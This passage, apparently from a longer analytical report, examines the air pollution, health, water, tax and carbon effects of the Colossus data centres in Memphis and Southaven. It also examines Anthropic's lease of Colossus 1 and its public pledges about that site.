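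A team at the University of Memphis found even less. The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* describes how the team fed the turbines' expected emissions into an EPA-recommended computer model of how exhaust spreads. The model predicted that PM2.5 would rise by about 1 per cent in Boxtown and in Riverview, another polluted neighbourhood 11 km away. PM2.5 was already above the national limit. Satellite data on fine particles showed no significant change after the site opened.

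The model's weakness is its inputs, which came from xAI. The company had told the county, for instance, that its turbines would emit 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year. Reuters' figure for 30 turbines in Southaven is more than 40 times as high. The machines and their controls differ, so xAI's number could be right, but any emissions the company left out would also be missing from the model's results. Chunrong Jia, who did the modelling, conceded in April 2025 that there was "huge uncertainty".

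The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Tennessee team looked at nitrogen dioxide and the Memphis team's satellite data covered particles. Gas turbines emit far more nitrogen dioxide than particles. Both findings are consistent with the site noticeably raising nitrogen dioxide at times without much changing the air people breathed on an average day.

### The city's two days of tests

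The city of Memphis commissioned its own tests in June 2025. Contractors sampled the air for about 12 hours on the 13th and again on the 16th, at sites in Boxtown, Whitehaven and Downtown. They tested for particles, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, formaldehyde, benzene and toluene. Young said they had found "no dangerous levels", and the city called the results "definitive and reassuring" in a news release, the Memphis Flyer reported. MLK50 noted that the city also described them in the same release as "only a snapshot in time".

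The SELC's main objection to the City of Memphis' air testing was that nobody had measured ozone, even though the county keeps failing the ozone standard. Experts also told TIME that testing for two days at three places was too little, and that the position of the samplers might not have met EPA guidance. The laboratory's notes in the city's *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) give some support to the complaint about position, as they record that staff tied one set of equipment to a pole under a building's overhang.

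The notes also show that the benzene test was not sensitive enough. One 12-hour sample came back as less than 0.011 parts per million, or 11 parts per billion. Benzene in city air is usually well below one part per billion, so the level could have risen tenfold without the test detecting it. The tests were more useful for formaldehyde and nitrogen dioxide, and on those two days they found nothing alarming.

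The Memphis researchers cited two days of laboratory tests in June 2025, apparently these ones, as confirmation of their model, so the objections to the tests weaken their case as well. They agreed that the area needed permanent monitors, which the neighbourhoods closest to the site have never had. In July 2025 Memphis Community Against Pollution announced its own $250,000 study, with nine monitors around the city.

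### Satellites over Southaven

The evidence is much stronger for Southaven, where xAI eventually installed more than four times as much turbine capacity as it had at Colossus 1. Two research teams have used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above North America and measures nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. It measures the whole column of gas between the ground and the upper atmosphere, which is a good way to find a source of pollution but doesn't directly give the concentration in the air people breathe.

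In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared satellite column measurements for each hour from April to July 2026 with those for the same hour and date in the previous two years. They took the column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the column over similar land 10 to 20 km away, to remove region-wide changes. The difference had grown by an amount equal to about half the earlier average column over the site. A second satellite also showed a rise, the most abnormal among 656 US urban places in any year since 2020. In August and September the increase was more than twice as large.

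The team then tested other explanations. The rise grew as xAI added turbines, stretched downwind and was strongest when the wind was weak, which points to a source on the site. Two nearby TVA gas plants would have had to emit about 75 times their actual output to cause the rise. A large data centre under construction in Louisiana, with no turbines running, caused no detectable change. These findings leave no obvious source other than the turbines.

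About 116,000 people, including 30,000 children, live in what the team calls the hotspot, the area with the largest increase. Roughly two-thirds of the residents are in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. About 76 per cent of all hotspot residents are Black, as are 93 per cent of those on the Tennessee side, and 27 per cent of all residents live below the poverty line. The hotspot has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor. The nearest is 25 km away and had reported no data for 2026 by the end of May.

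Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, also found that nitrogen dioxide had risen by half, in their case within 10 km of the plant. The two teams differ on how much NOx the turbines were emitting. The table compares their figures with Reuters' estimate and the limits in Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | NOx (kg per hour) |
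|---|---|---|
| Permit of March 2026 | 41 permanent turbines, all with catalysts, at their limits | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues | The temporary turbines as they ran, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| Reuters | 30 temporary turbines running constantly at 80 per cent | about 260 |
| Gauld and colleagues | The temporary turbines as they ran, March to mid-August 2026 | 870 |

The gap between 216 and 870 kg an hour is too large to be explained by the slightly different dates. Gauld and colleagues estimated the higher figure from the plume. Their method had given readings that were too low at seven power stations with known emissions, so they multiplied their Southaven result by 1.78. Without that correction, their estimate would have been 489 kg an hour, still more than double the lower figure. Qiang and colleagues calculated the lower figure from a list of the turbines, the emissions of each model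 and how much each one ran. They checked it against scheduled gas deliveries to the site, which implied between 181 and 309 kg an hour later in the summer.

The gas deliveries limit how much fuel the turbines can have burned. For the higher estimate to be right, the turbines would have to emit several times as much NOx per unit of gas as similar machines do in tests. That could happen if the controls were working badly, but nobody has shown that it did. The lower figure, which is still more than four times the limit for the permanent plant, is probably safer to use until someone measures emissions at the stacks.

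Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines in Southaven, put up three air monitors at her home. Over four months, PM2.5 was above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, according to a preliminary analysis reported by Scientific American. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what a Southaven family breathes. But the monitors couldn't identify the source of the particles, there are no readings from before the turbines arrived, and home sensors often read too high in humid weather.

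The noise is worse than the air for Logsdon's children, because it keeps them awake. An acoustics firm estimated in March 2026 that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background noise in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. xAI's $7 million sound wall hasn't solved the problem, and residents have sued over lost sleep and falling property values. The mayor advised homeowners to "consider selling", according to CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*. Logsdon doubts that her family could afford to move.

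### From polluted air to illness

Alexis Humphreys, who lives in Boxtown, held up her inhaler at a county hearing in April 2025 and asked, "How come I can't breathe at home and y'all get to breathe at home?" That July, at 28, she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years. Her neighbour Easter Knox, 76, had stopped opening her windows because of a smell like rotten cabbage. Doctors had diagnosed her with COPD the year before. Austin Dalgo, a doctor in South Memphis, told TIME that the turbines were causing "a public health crisis".

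Nobody can say whether the turbines caused any of this. NOx can set off an asthma attack, so Humphreys could well be right about hers. COPD usually takes many years to develop, so xAI is an unlikely cause of Knox's illness, though dirty air could make it worse. The smell is weak evidence, because sulphur compounds produce it and the area also has a refinery and a sewage works. Dalgo was more careful elsewhere in the interview, saying he wouldn't be surprised if some of the problems he saw came from the turbines.

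The health figures for the sites come from models, and no study has counted patients before and after the turbines arrived. Qiang and colleagues used their estimate of the Southaven emissions to calculate how much NOx would turn into fine particles as it drifted, how many people would breathe them, and how many more would die early at the rates found in long-term studies of American adults. Their main estimate was 4.4 early deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. Using a newer study of the link between particles and deaths raises the number to 8.5. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, Gauld and colleagues' figure for NOx would raise the 4.4 to about 18.

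These deaths are statistical estimates, so no doctor could identify the people who died. Most of them would not be neighbours of the plant, because the particles take hours to form, and half of the deaths in the model occur more than about 150 km away. Mississippi has 18 per cent of the total and Tennessee 35 per cent. The nitrogen dioxide stays close to the turbines, but the model leaves out the asthma it may cause, along with ozone and the particles that the turbines emit directly. The model therefore excludes much of what the residents are complaining about.

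Michael Cork, the biostatistician who studied the Virginia site, has modelled the permanent Southaven plant for the SELC. He put the health damage at up to $44 million a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch. That is close to the $49 million estimate for the temporary turbines, even though the permanent ones will have catalysts and a much lower NOx limit, probably because Cork counted more kinds of pollution. If so, the estimate for the temporary turbines is too low, and replacing them will help the neighbours less than the drop in NOx suggests. The SELC is a party to the dispute, so an independent check would be useful.

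Qiang and colleagues' paper found that, for each unit of electricity, the turbines do about as much total harm to health as ordinary grid power, which helps xAI's case. The turbines' NOx does about 3.6 times as much harm as the grid's, but the totals are similar when sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because the regional grid still burns coal. The comparison doesn't help residents of Southaven, where the plant has added to the pollution from everyone else's electricity.

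By July 2026 only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had catalysts. The other 55 produced 98 per cent of the NOx, and fitting catalysts to them would have prevented 88 per cent of the modelled deaths. xAI clearly knew how to do this, since it had already fitted catalysts to the first 14. At Colossus 1 the county's permit requires catalysts on all 15 turbines it allows, so the air there should now be better than when Humphreys spoke.

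### The water-recycling plant

Data centres often use water for cooling, and Memphis gets its drinking water from an unusually pure aquifer under the city. When xAI arrived, local campaigners feared it would draw heavily on the aquifer. The company offered to build an $80 million plant near Colossus 1 that would clean treated sewage well enough for cooling. The TVA and Nucor, which runs a steel mill nearby, agreed to use the recycled water too, so the project could have left the aquifer better off than before xAI came. Sarah Houston, who runs the campaign group Protect Our Aquifer, called it a "huge step in the right direction" in 2025. She also asked what would happen to the plant if xAI left.

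xAI stopped work with the plant partly built. Doug McGowen, the head of the city's utility, told the council that he had found out "at the same time as everyone else". He said that xAI had restructured and brought in a new engineering team, and that SpaceXAI's president had told him construction could restart in the first quarter of 2027. Houston told the council that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. At the price in Anthropic's October prospectus, that is about one day's rent.

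The city can't force the company to finish, because officials never got a binding agreement. The city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, dismissed Houston's presentation as "cute", but under questioning she acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership". Jeff Warren, a council member, said xAI could have built sites that didn't use water but chose not to, "because they're in a race against time".

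Until the recycled water plant opens, any cooling water for Colossus 1 most likely comes from the city supply, which the utility pumps from the aquifer. The TVA and Nucor can't switch to recycled water until then either. The effect on the aquifer depends on how much water the sites use, but the council's argument was mostly about trust. Residents had heard promises from companies before, and even xAI's critics had welcomed this one.

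## The case for the deal

Anthropic has defended the deal almost entirely as a way to give its customers more access to Claude. The claim that Colossus is good for Memphis comes mostly from its owner, the chamber of commerce and the mayor. Independent writers who defend the choice of site are harder to find, even among those who think critics exaggerate AI's environmental harm.

### Too many users and too few chips

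Before May 2026 Anthropic rationed Claude by giving each subscriber an allowance for every five hours, and anyone who used it up had to wait for the next period. Anthropic then made work at busy times use up the allowance faster. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) gives the busy period as 5 am to 11 am in California, when office hours in Europe and the Americas overlap. A programmer in London could therefore use up the allowance by mid-afternoon. Alderson argues that shifting demand to quieter hours helps only up to a point when demand is growing this fast, and that a company then has to ration harder. Anthropic would have been doing so while Google and OpenAI competed for the same customers.

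Anthropic had already arranged more capacity through other deals listed in the announcement, including up to 5 GW from Amazon, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026, and another 5 GW from Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027. But deals like these depend on finishing buildings, connecting power and installing chips, and Alderson says many such projects are running late.

Colossus 1 was already finished, and its owner had more chips than it needed. The analyst Antoine Chkaiban estimated that Grok was bringing in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). SpaceX could provide more than 300 MW within a month, and no other deal on Anthropic's list promised similar capacity so soon. The extra capacity seems to have helped. By June, Alderson found that the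 peak-time shortage had eased, although the service was still unreliable.

The shortage is a good explanation of why Anthropic wanted the site, but it is weaker as a defence because Anthropic's own decisions partly caused it. In February, Amodei said the company was careful about spending on data centres because if its growth forecasts were off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). That caution was reasonable, but it meant accepting a risk of running short. When that happened, Anthropic could have raised prices, stopped taking new subscribers or kept the limits in place, but it would have lost money or customers. Renting Colossus avoided most of those losses, and critics object that people living near gas turbines now bear some of the burden instead.

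The shortage is also a weaker excuse for Anthropic's later commitments. In May it had to act within weeks. By October it had agreed to pay about two and a half times as much each month, and Amazon's first gigawatt was nearly due. Demand may still have exceeded supply, but Anthropic had had five months to ask SpaceX for cleaner power or better pollution controls. It may have done so, but the contracts are not public.

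The obstacle to using cleaner electricity was probably time rather than money. Alderson estimates that grid electricity for 300 MW of chips would cost about $160 million a year in Tennessee, or roughly 1 per cent of the $15 billion Anthropic was then paying. The fee also covers chips at Colossus 2, so the true share is probably nearer 2 per cent. Cleaner electricity at twice the price would hardly have changed the cost of the deal. In a statement on the deal quoted by the Memphis Flyer, SpaceX said that demand for compute "is outpacing what terrestrial power, land, and cooling can deliver".

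### The electricity-price pledge

Anthropic promised on 11 February 2026 that its data centres would not make electricity more expensive for ordinary customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026). The promise addresses a real grievance. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* says that electricity prices rose 7.1 per cent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, and that several reports name AI data centres as the main cause. Data centres raise bills because utilities build new lines and substations for them and spread the cost over all customers, and because the extra demand pushes up the market price of power.

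Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* addresses both, but its promises depend on who develops the data centre.

| Effect | Data centres Anthropic develops with partners | Existing data centres it leases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of grid upgrades | Anthropic pays all of it | No specific promise |
| Higher prices caused by extra demand | Anthropic works to add new generation and, until that is running, pays for the estimated increase | "Exploring further ways" to address the effect |
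| Air pollution | No specific promise | No specific promise |
| Carbon emissions | No specific promise | No specific promise |

The text also says Anthropic wants to be a "responsible neighbor", which includes "addressing environmental impacts". The only example it gives is cooling technology that uses less water.

Colossus 1 was an existing data centre when Anthropic leased it, so only the weaker promise in the right-hand column seems to apply. The May announcement described a commitment to cover any increase in consumer prices "caused by our data centers in the US" but left out the exception for leased sites. A reader in Memphis could easily have thought the commitment included Colossus 1.

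Even the stronger promise would not help the people who live near the turbines. A data centre that makes its own electricity takes little from the grid, so it has little effect on local electricity bills. The Southaven turbines also count as new generation, which the pledge asks for. A company could therefore comply fully with the pledge while running dozens of turbines without catalysts beside a housing estate. The White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, launched in March and signed by xAI, has the same gap. It asks AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" their own power. Scientific American points out that this pledge encourages the kind of project now in dispute in Southaven.

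Amodei seemed to promise more when he announced Anthropic's pledge. He told NBC News in February that building AI responsibly "can't stop at the technology" and "has to extend to the infrastructure behind it". His next sentence was about who pays for the power, so he may have meant only the cost. But taken at face value, his words set the standard that the residents and Joshi want Anthropic to meet.

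### Anthropic's answer to the critics

Anthropic does not seem to have publicly answered the complaints about the turbines. The closest it came was in August, when a spokesperson said the company was engaging with community members and officials in Memphis, including the mayor. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), which reports this statement, includes no comment from Anthropic on air pollution, permits or whether it had asked SpaceX to change anything.

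The company has said almost as little about its emissions in general. Joshi says that when journalists asked for information, Anthropic sent them to a blog post that he thinks used misleading framing to make the technology industry's climate footprint look small. He adds that Anthropic first disclosed something meaningful about how much energy Claude uses, and where, when it announced the Colossus deal. Raimonde and Maxwell found that by August Anthropic had published no emissions figures, sustainability report or net-zero target, although it had joined Frontier, a group of companies that pay for carbon removal. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all publish their emissions.

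A California law should change some of this. It is due to start taking effect in November 2026 and requires large companies to report the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they use. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to comply. But Anthropic rents its data centres, so it may be able to count their emissions as supply-chain emissions, which companies don't have to report until 2027. In that case, its first report could leave out Colossus.

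Anthropic had ordinary reasons to say little, since it was preparing to sell shares, its landlord was being sued, and anything it said about the turbines could have ended up in court. These don't explain why it had so little to say about the climate. In November, as the shares went on sale, Greenpeace accused Anthropic of asking small investors to join it in "throwing the planet into the climate furnace". Yoder (2026) wrote in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* that climate change was one subject the company didn't talk about much.

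### Jobs and taxes in Memphis

The local case for Colossus predates the Anthropic deal. In June 2025, xAI said it was investing billions of dollars in the city, paying millions in local taxes and creating hundreds of jobs (Sainz, 2025, *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*). It was also paying for a $35 million substation and a water-recycling plant that it later stopped building. The Greater Memphis Chamber expected 500 well-paid jobs. It forecast tens of millions of dollars in city and county property tax in the first year and as much as $100 million in 2026, according to a joint investigation by ProPublica and MLK50.

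The tax claim is stronger than the jobs claim. Data centres cost a great deal to build and need few people to run. On the chamber's own figures, xAI was investing $12 billion for 500 jobs, or $24 million per job. But a data centre's expensive equipment can also generate a lot of tax revenue, and Mayor Young says xAI didn't ask for a discount. That is unusual in Memphis, where companies often negotiate property-tax cuts of up to 75 per cent. Young has since warned another developer not to seek a tax break, according to The Daily Memphian's *Young says he blocked tax incentive for data center*.

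xAI sought no tax incentives, which brought the city more money but also meant, ProPublica found, that no public body had to review the project. People in Boxtown therefore lost a chance to object before the site opened.

Young's best argument is the money the project brings to the city. In The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*, he asked whether Memphis was better off without the project or "with an additional $32 million to invest" in schools, infrastructure and housing. An ordinance reserves 25 per cent of the company's city property tax, up to $100 million, for public projects in postcode areas within five miles of two of the company's sites. If the $32 million is the city's yearly share, those areas would get about $8 million a year. The company has also promised to pay for repairs and new sports fields at four local schools.

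Only 1 per cent of the fund is for environmental work, which would be $1 million even if the fund reached its cap. So the ordinance does more to compensate people for living near the site than to protect them from it. The tax forecasts are also hard to check, because neither xAI nor the city seems to have published how much tax the company paid. In *Mayor Young on xAI* (Young, 2025), the mayor rejected the idea of a choice between the environment and the economy, and spoke of communities that had "waited far too long for real investment". Marilyn Gooch, whose family has lived in Boxtown for seven generations, heard a chamber official make the financial case at a church, and told ProPublica that "not all money is good money".

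The chamber damaged its own case in June 2025 with a postcard to residents that showed the logos of nine public agencies and said they had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. Two of them, including the city's utility, told reporters they had no such authority, and only two of the nine clearly oversee the site's effect on air and health. Bobby White, who wrote the text, said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. He also made a better argument, that residents who dislike what a company is allowed to do should try to change the rules. But that assumes xAI was following the existing rules, which the residents' lawyers dispute.

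Southaven's mayor said in January that the expansion could bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. The city's share in 2028 would be nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. If the $60 million is a yearly figure, it exceeds the $49 million a year of health damage that Qiang and colleagues estimated for the temporary turbines. But most of the early deaths in that estimate would be outside Mississippi, among people who have no claim on Southaven's revenue.

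Most of these benefits don't depend on Anthropic, unless the site would otherwise have stood empty. SpaceX owns the buildings and the chips, and the property tax is the same whoever uses them. Anthropic could also invest in the city itself, and Young clearly hoped it would. On the day of the deal he said the company's staff had "expressed genuine interest in becoming a great neighbor in Memphis, not just a tenant". Joseph Ryan Kelly, who trains teachers at a Memphis college, replied in *On xAI, Mayor Young is gaslighting Memphis* that if the mayor thought the partnership was unequivocally good news, he was "badly misreading the moment". By August Anthropic's spokesperson was still describing conversations and did not mention money.

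Young had become more guarded by September. At a conference in Washington, the commentator Angela Rye asked him about doing business with Musk and brought up Flint and Jackson, two cities whose water systems had failed. "It's not about trusting him," Young replied, according to Black Information Network's *Memphis Mayor Says He's 'Not For' Elon Musk, Defends SpaceXAI Ties* (2026). He said his job was to negotiate investments for residents and cited a $200 million water-recycling plant near Colossus 1, though it was only half-built.

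### Does "AI uses very little energy" apply here?

Some writers think the environmental criticism of AI is badly exaggerated, usually because they consider a single user's footprint small. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT request used about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, roughly what a 10-watt light bulb uses in two minutes. By that estimate, people who worry about their own emissions could reduce them far more by driving less or using less heating than by giving up chatbots.

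The carbon part of the argument still mostly holds for a site with its own turbines. At about 500 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a 0.3 watt-hour request would emit 0.15 grams. A thousand requests would emit about as much as driving a petrol car for a kilometre. Leaking methane and the power used for cooling would add to this, but not enough to change the conclusion. Heavier use might change it, because much of the demand behind the deal came from Claude Code, and a long programming session can involve hundreds of requests, many of them much bigger than a typical chatbot question.

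The argument fails for local air pollution. Dividing the exhaust among millions of users makes each person's share tiny, but the people next to the turbines breathe the exhaust from all the requests. An estimate of electricity per request also doesn't show whether the turbines have catalysts. Willison (2025) wrote that the turbines at Colossus 1 had none in June 2025, though catalysts would have cut the NOx in their exhaust from 9 parts per million to 2.

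Water raises a similar problem. Although Willison links to Masley's essay *The AI water issue is fake*, data centres can use a small share of a country's water and still matter to one city's supply. *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Colossus 1 will go on using Memphis's drinking water for cooling.

Masley and Willison both criticised the deal, and neither used the general argument to excuse this site. Willison had already said in June 2025 that the Memphis data centre should be "the biggest environmental scandal in AI right now".

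## Where the electricity comes from and how much carbon it emits

Critics often describe both sites as fossil-fuelled. That was accurate for Colossus 2 until at least late November 2026, when SpaceX was connecting it to the public grid. Colossus 1 is harder to classify, because it has a large grid connection and its owner has removed most of the turbines that made it notorious. The two usual methods of counting the grid's emissions also give quite different carbon figures in Memphis.

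### Colossus 1's move to the grid

The old Electrolux building had an 8 MW electricity supply, far too little for 100,000 AI chips, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In a letter to Musk, the Democratic congressman Pallone (2026) wrote that at least 16 were on the site by 12 June 2024, with a combined capacity of 105 MW. By the spring of 2025 there were 35.

The grid connection grew more slowly. Any customer that wants more than 100 MW needs approval from the board of TVA, the federal utility that supplies Memphis's city utility. The board approved 150 MW for xAI on 7 November 2024, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024), and another 150 MW on 12 February 2026, according to Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*. Satellite pictures fit the second date. In September 2025, the third substation looked finished to Epoch AI but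 had no cables to the building. The cables were there by February 2026.

xAI took turbines away as the grid supply grew. The county's permit of July 2025 allows 15, but the energy-data firm Cleanview found only 12 in a satellite picture from 13 May 2026. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts their combined capacity at 198 MW and the grid supply at 300 MW, so the grid makes up about three-fifths of the site's total.

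TVA has approved 300 MW, but the site may be using much less. In August 2026 the city's utility was supplying less than 160 MW to both of the company's Memphis campuses, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). That figure may be out of date, because it is so close to the first 150 MW approval. If it was current, the second 150 MW was not yet in use six months after the board's vote.

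The amount of power the grid supplies determines how hard the turbines work. SpaceX doesn't seem to have published their running hours, but they can be roughly estimated from the site's electricity use. Joshi's estimate that Colossus 1 uses 2.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year means an average draw of 331 MW. If the grid supplies 300 MW of that, the 12 turbines are mostly a backup and need to supply only 31 MW, about a sixth of their capacity. If the grid supplies 160 MW, they have to supply 171 MW, which means running at 86 per cent of capacity all year. Even with 300 MW from the grid, the site would need the turbines at its busiest, because Epoch AI's method implies a peak draw of about 476 MW.

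The turbines may also have to take over when the grid is short of power. Hardiman's *TVA board to vote on powering xAI* cites a person familiar with xAI's plans as saying that the company would stop drawing power from the grid if TVA's system came under stress. The batteries would last less than two hours, so in a longer emergency SpaceX would have to burn more gas or switch off chips.

Solar power will supply only a small share of the site's electricity. Joshi counted 30 MW of panels beside the site, but Cleanview lists a 100 MW project there, which Seven States Power is building. With the same amount of sun, 100 MW would supply about 6 per cent of the site's electricity.

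### What TVA burns

TVA supplies about 10 million people in seven states. It says that 60 per cent of the electricity it delivers is carbon-free, Fortune (2025) reported; the rest comes from coal and gas. Wind and solar supplied only about 4 per cent of its electricity in late 2024, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*, so nearly all the carbon-free power comes from nuclear reactors and dams.

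If the grid supplies 300 MW, about 46 per cent of Colossus 1's electricity comes from fossil fuels, counting both this grid mix and the on-site turbines. If the grid supplies 160 MW, the share is about 71 per cent. In both cases, calling the site "gas-powered" is an exaggeration, but it is not a clean site.

TVA wants 10,000 MW of solar by 2035, up from about 4,000 MW. It also plans to have a 1,500 MW gas plant by 2032, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026). US regulators have allowed TVA to build a small nuclear reactor in Tennessee, but it has not decided whether to go ahead.

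### The turbines for Colossus 2

Colossus 2 had almost no grid power for its first year. In August 2025 the city's utility was supplying half a megawatt, which Infrastructure Research compares to the needs of a small office. The chips ran on a growing number of turbines in Southaven. The table includes only temporary turbines, most of them on trailers. Its figures come from Cleanview, Scientific American, the Nashville public radio station WPLN, and reports of the NAACP's lawsuit and Reuters' investigation.

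| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Who counted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Not given | Cleanview |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | Cleanview |
| April 2026 | 33 | Not given | The NAACP, in its lawsuit |
| May 2026 | 46 | About 1,000 MW | Mississippi's regulator |
| 13 May 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from a satellite picture |
| June 2026 | 60 | Not given | Mississippi's regulator |
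| 14 July 2026 | 59, at least 57 of them in Mississippi | About 1,400 MW | Reuters, from the regulator's emails; capacity from WPLN |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Mississippi's regulator |

The counts differ mainly because xAI was adding turbines quickly. Reuters relied on emails that would have been weeks old when it published. The two figures for May are harder to reconcile, but a satellite picture shows every machine on the site, including any xAI had not yet reported or switched on.

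The permanent plant is a separate set of 41 turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW, which Mississippi approved in March 2026. Cleanview saw none of them in mid-May, but by July at least 27 were under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* describes eight units that are probably the largest on the permit. Under an agreement of 30 July, SpaceX must retire the temporary turbines in stages as the permanent ones start. Thirteen of the oldest can run until the end of 2026, and the newest can stay until July 2027.

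The permanent plant will emit far less NOx but probably not much less carbon dioxide, because catalysts don't remove carbon dioxide and at least 17 of the turbines are a model that xAI already uses in Southaven. SpaceX has also ordered five much larger turbines, with a total capacity of 1,900 MW. Utilities often use turbines of this kind in combined-cycle plants, which are more efficient, but it is unclear whether SpaceX will do the same.

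Colossus 2 is now getting a grid connection as well. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reported that SpaceX had asked TVA to supply the site directly. On 20 August TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW for the SpaceX subsidiary that owns the site. On 29 November Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power", and The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the next day that the link was official. TVA had not confirmed Musk's figure, which is almost ten times the minimum that its board approved. SpaceX could use all of the additional power to run new chips, without switching off any turbines, because Epoch AI expects the site's computing hardware to need over 60 per cent more power by early 2027.

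### Average and marginal emissions

A grid's average emissions rate is its total emissions divided by the electricity it generates, and an analyst applies that same rate to every customer. Marginal emissions are only the extra emissions from plants that run more because of the new demand.

Suppose a small grid gets 60 MW from reactors and dams and 40 MW from gas, and a new data centre needs 10 MW. The reactors are already running at full power and the rivers carry no more water than before, so a gas plant has to supply the extra 10 MW. More than half of the data centre's electricity is clean by the average method, but all of it comes from gas by the marginal method.

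Researchers use both average and marginal emissions. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, used averages for 403 large sites, giving each one a share of the power plants on its regional grid. It found the sites' electricity was 52 per cent more carbon-intensive than the national average. Better Data Center Project used marginal emissions for the data centres that supply Anthropic, so it gave them no credit for existing wind and solar farms, which would have sold their electricity anyway.

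The average method is good for dividing up responsibility for an existing grid. The marginal method is better for measuring how much Colossus has added to emissions, which is mostly what its critics are asking. Its weakness is that it relies on a guess about which plants respond to the new demand. On a given afternoon, that might be an old coal plant. Over ten years, it depends on what the utility builds. If TVA built reactors to meet new demand, the marginal figure would fall sharply, but the plans it has announced include a lot of gas. A full gigawatt for Colossus 2 would take up two-thirds of the capacity of the gas plant due by 2032.

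### Colossus 1's carbon, calculated three ways

The calculation needs an emission factor for each source of electricity, meaning the carbon released per megawatt-hour (MWh).

The emission factor for the on-site turbines comes from an SELC estimate, reported by WPLN, that 59 turbines in Southaven with a capacity of 1,400 MW would emit 7 to 8 million tons of CO2e a year if they ran all the time. That is 0.57 to 0.65 tons per MWh, so 0.6 is a reasonable figure. It is a little higher than the 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh typical of a simple-cycle turbine, perhaps because the SELC took its rates from permits, where rates tend to be set high as a precaution.

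If coal and gas each provide half of TVA's fossil electricity, and emit about 1 and 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh respectively, that electricity averages 0.7 tonnes per MWh. Fossil fuels supply 40 per cent of TVA's electricity, so the average for the whole mix is 0.28 tonnes per MWh, compared with a US average of about 0.35. A larger share of coal would raise TVA's figure.

The marginal emissions factor is the least certain figure. Better Data Center Project estimates 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of CO2e per MWh, or about 0.48 tonnes, for Anthropic's sites. This estimate covers sites across the country and includes some on-site gas, so it is only a proxy for the emission rate of TVA's marginal plants. It is plausible because it falls between the rates for an efficient gas plant and a mix of gas and coal.

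The table applies these factors to 2.9 TWh a year. The first and last rows are the simple cases, and the middle two use the competing figures for the grid supply.

| Source of Colossus 1's electricity | Million tonnes a year, grid at average rate (0.28) | Million tonnes a year, grid at marginal rate (0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| All from on-site turbines (0.6) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 160 MW from the grid, the rest from turbines | 1.3 | 1.6 |
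| 300 MW from the grid, the rest from turbines | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| All from the grid | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Moving the site entirely from turbines to the grid would halve its emissions as calculated by the average method, but cut them by only a fifth by the marginal method. Emissions would be about 2.9 million tonnes, far more than from the turbines, if TVA met the whole demand by generating more power from coal, and about 0.9 million tonnes if it used only modern combined-cycle gas plants.

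Guidi and colleagues' method also supports the total of 2.9 TWh. They assumed that large data centres use 66 per cent of their capacity on average, which for a 476 MW peak comes to nearly 2.8 TWh a year.

None of these figures fully includes methane that leaks before the gas reaches a power plant. If 2 per cent leaked, it would raise the turbines' emissions by about 0.12 tonnes of CO2e per MWh, or a fifth. Leaks also add to the emissions of the grid's gas plants, but by less per MWh because those plants burn less gas for each unit of electricity.

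Joshi's solar calculation assumes that all the electricity at Colossus 1 comes from on-site gas. The site would then emit 1.7 million tonnes, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 million in the realistic cases. The assumption could therefore overstate emissions only slightly or by almost a factor of two.

Joshi also argues that a grid connection and a large solar array would not have cut the harm "by a massive margin", because Tennessee's grid is carbon-intensive. If he means TVA's average mix, he is wrong, since a grid connection alone would roughly halve the emissions. His argument is much stronger if he means marginal emissions, but he doesn't mention them.

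### Colossus 2's carbon

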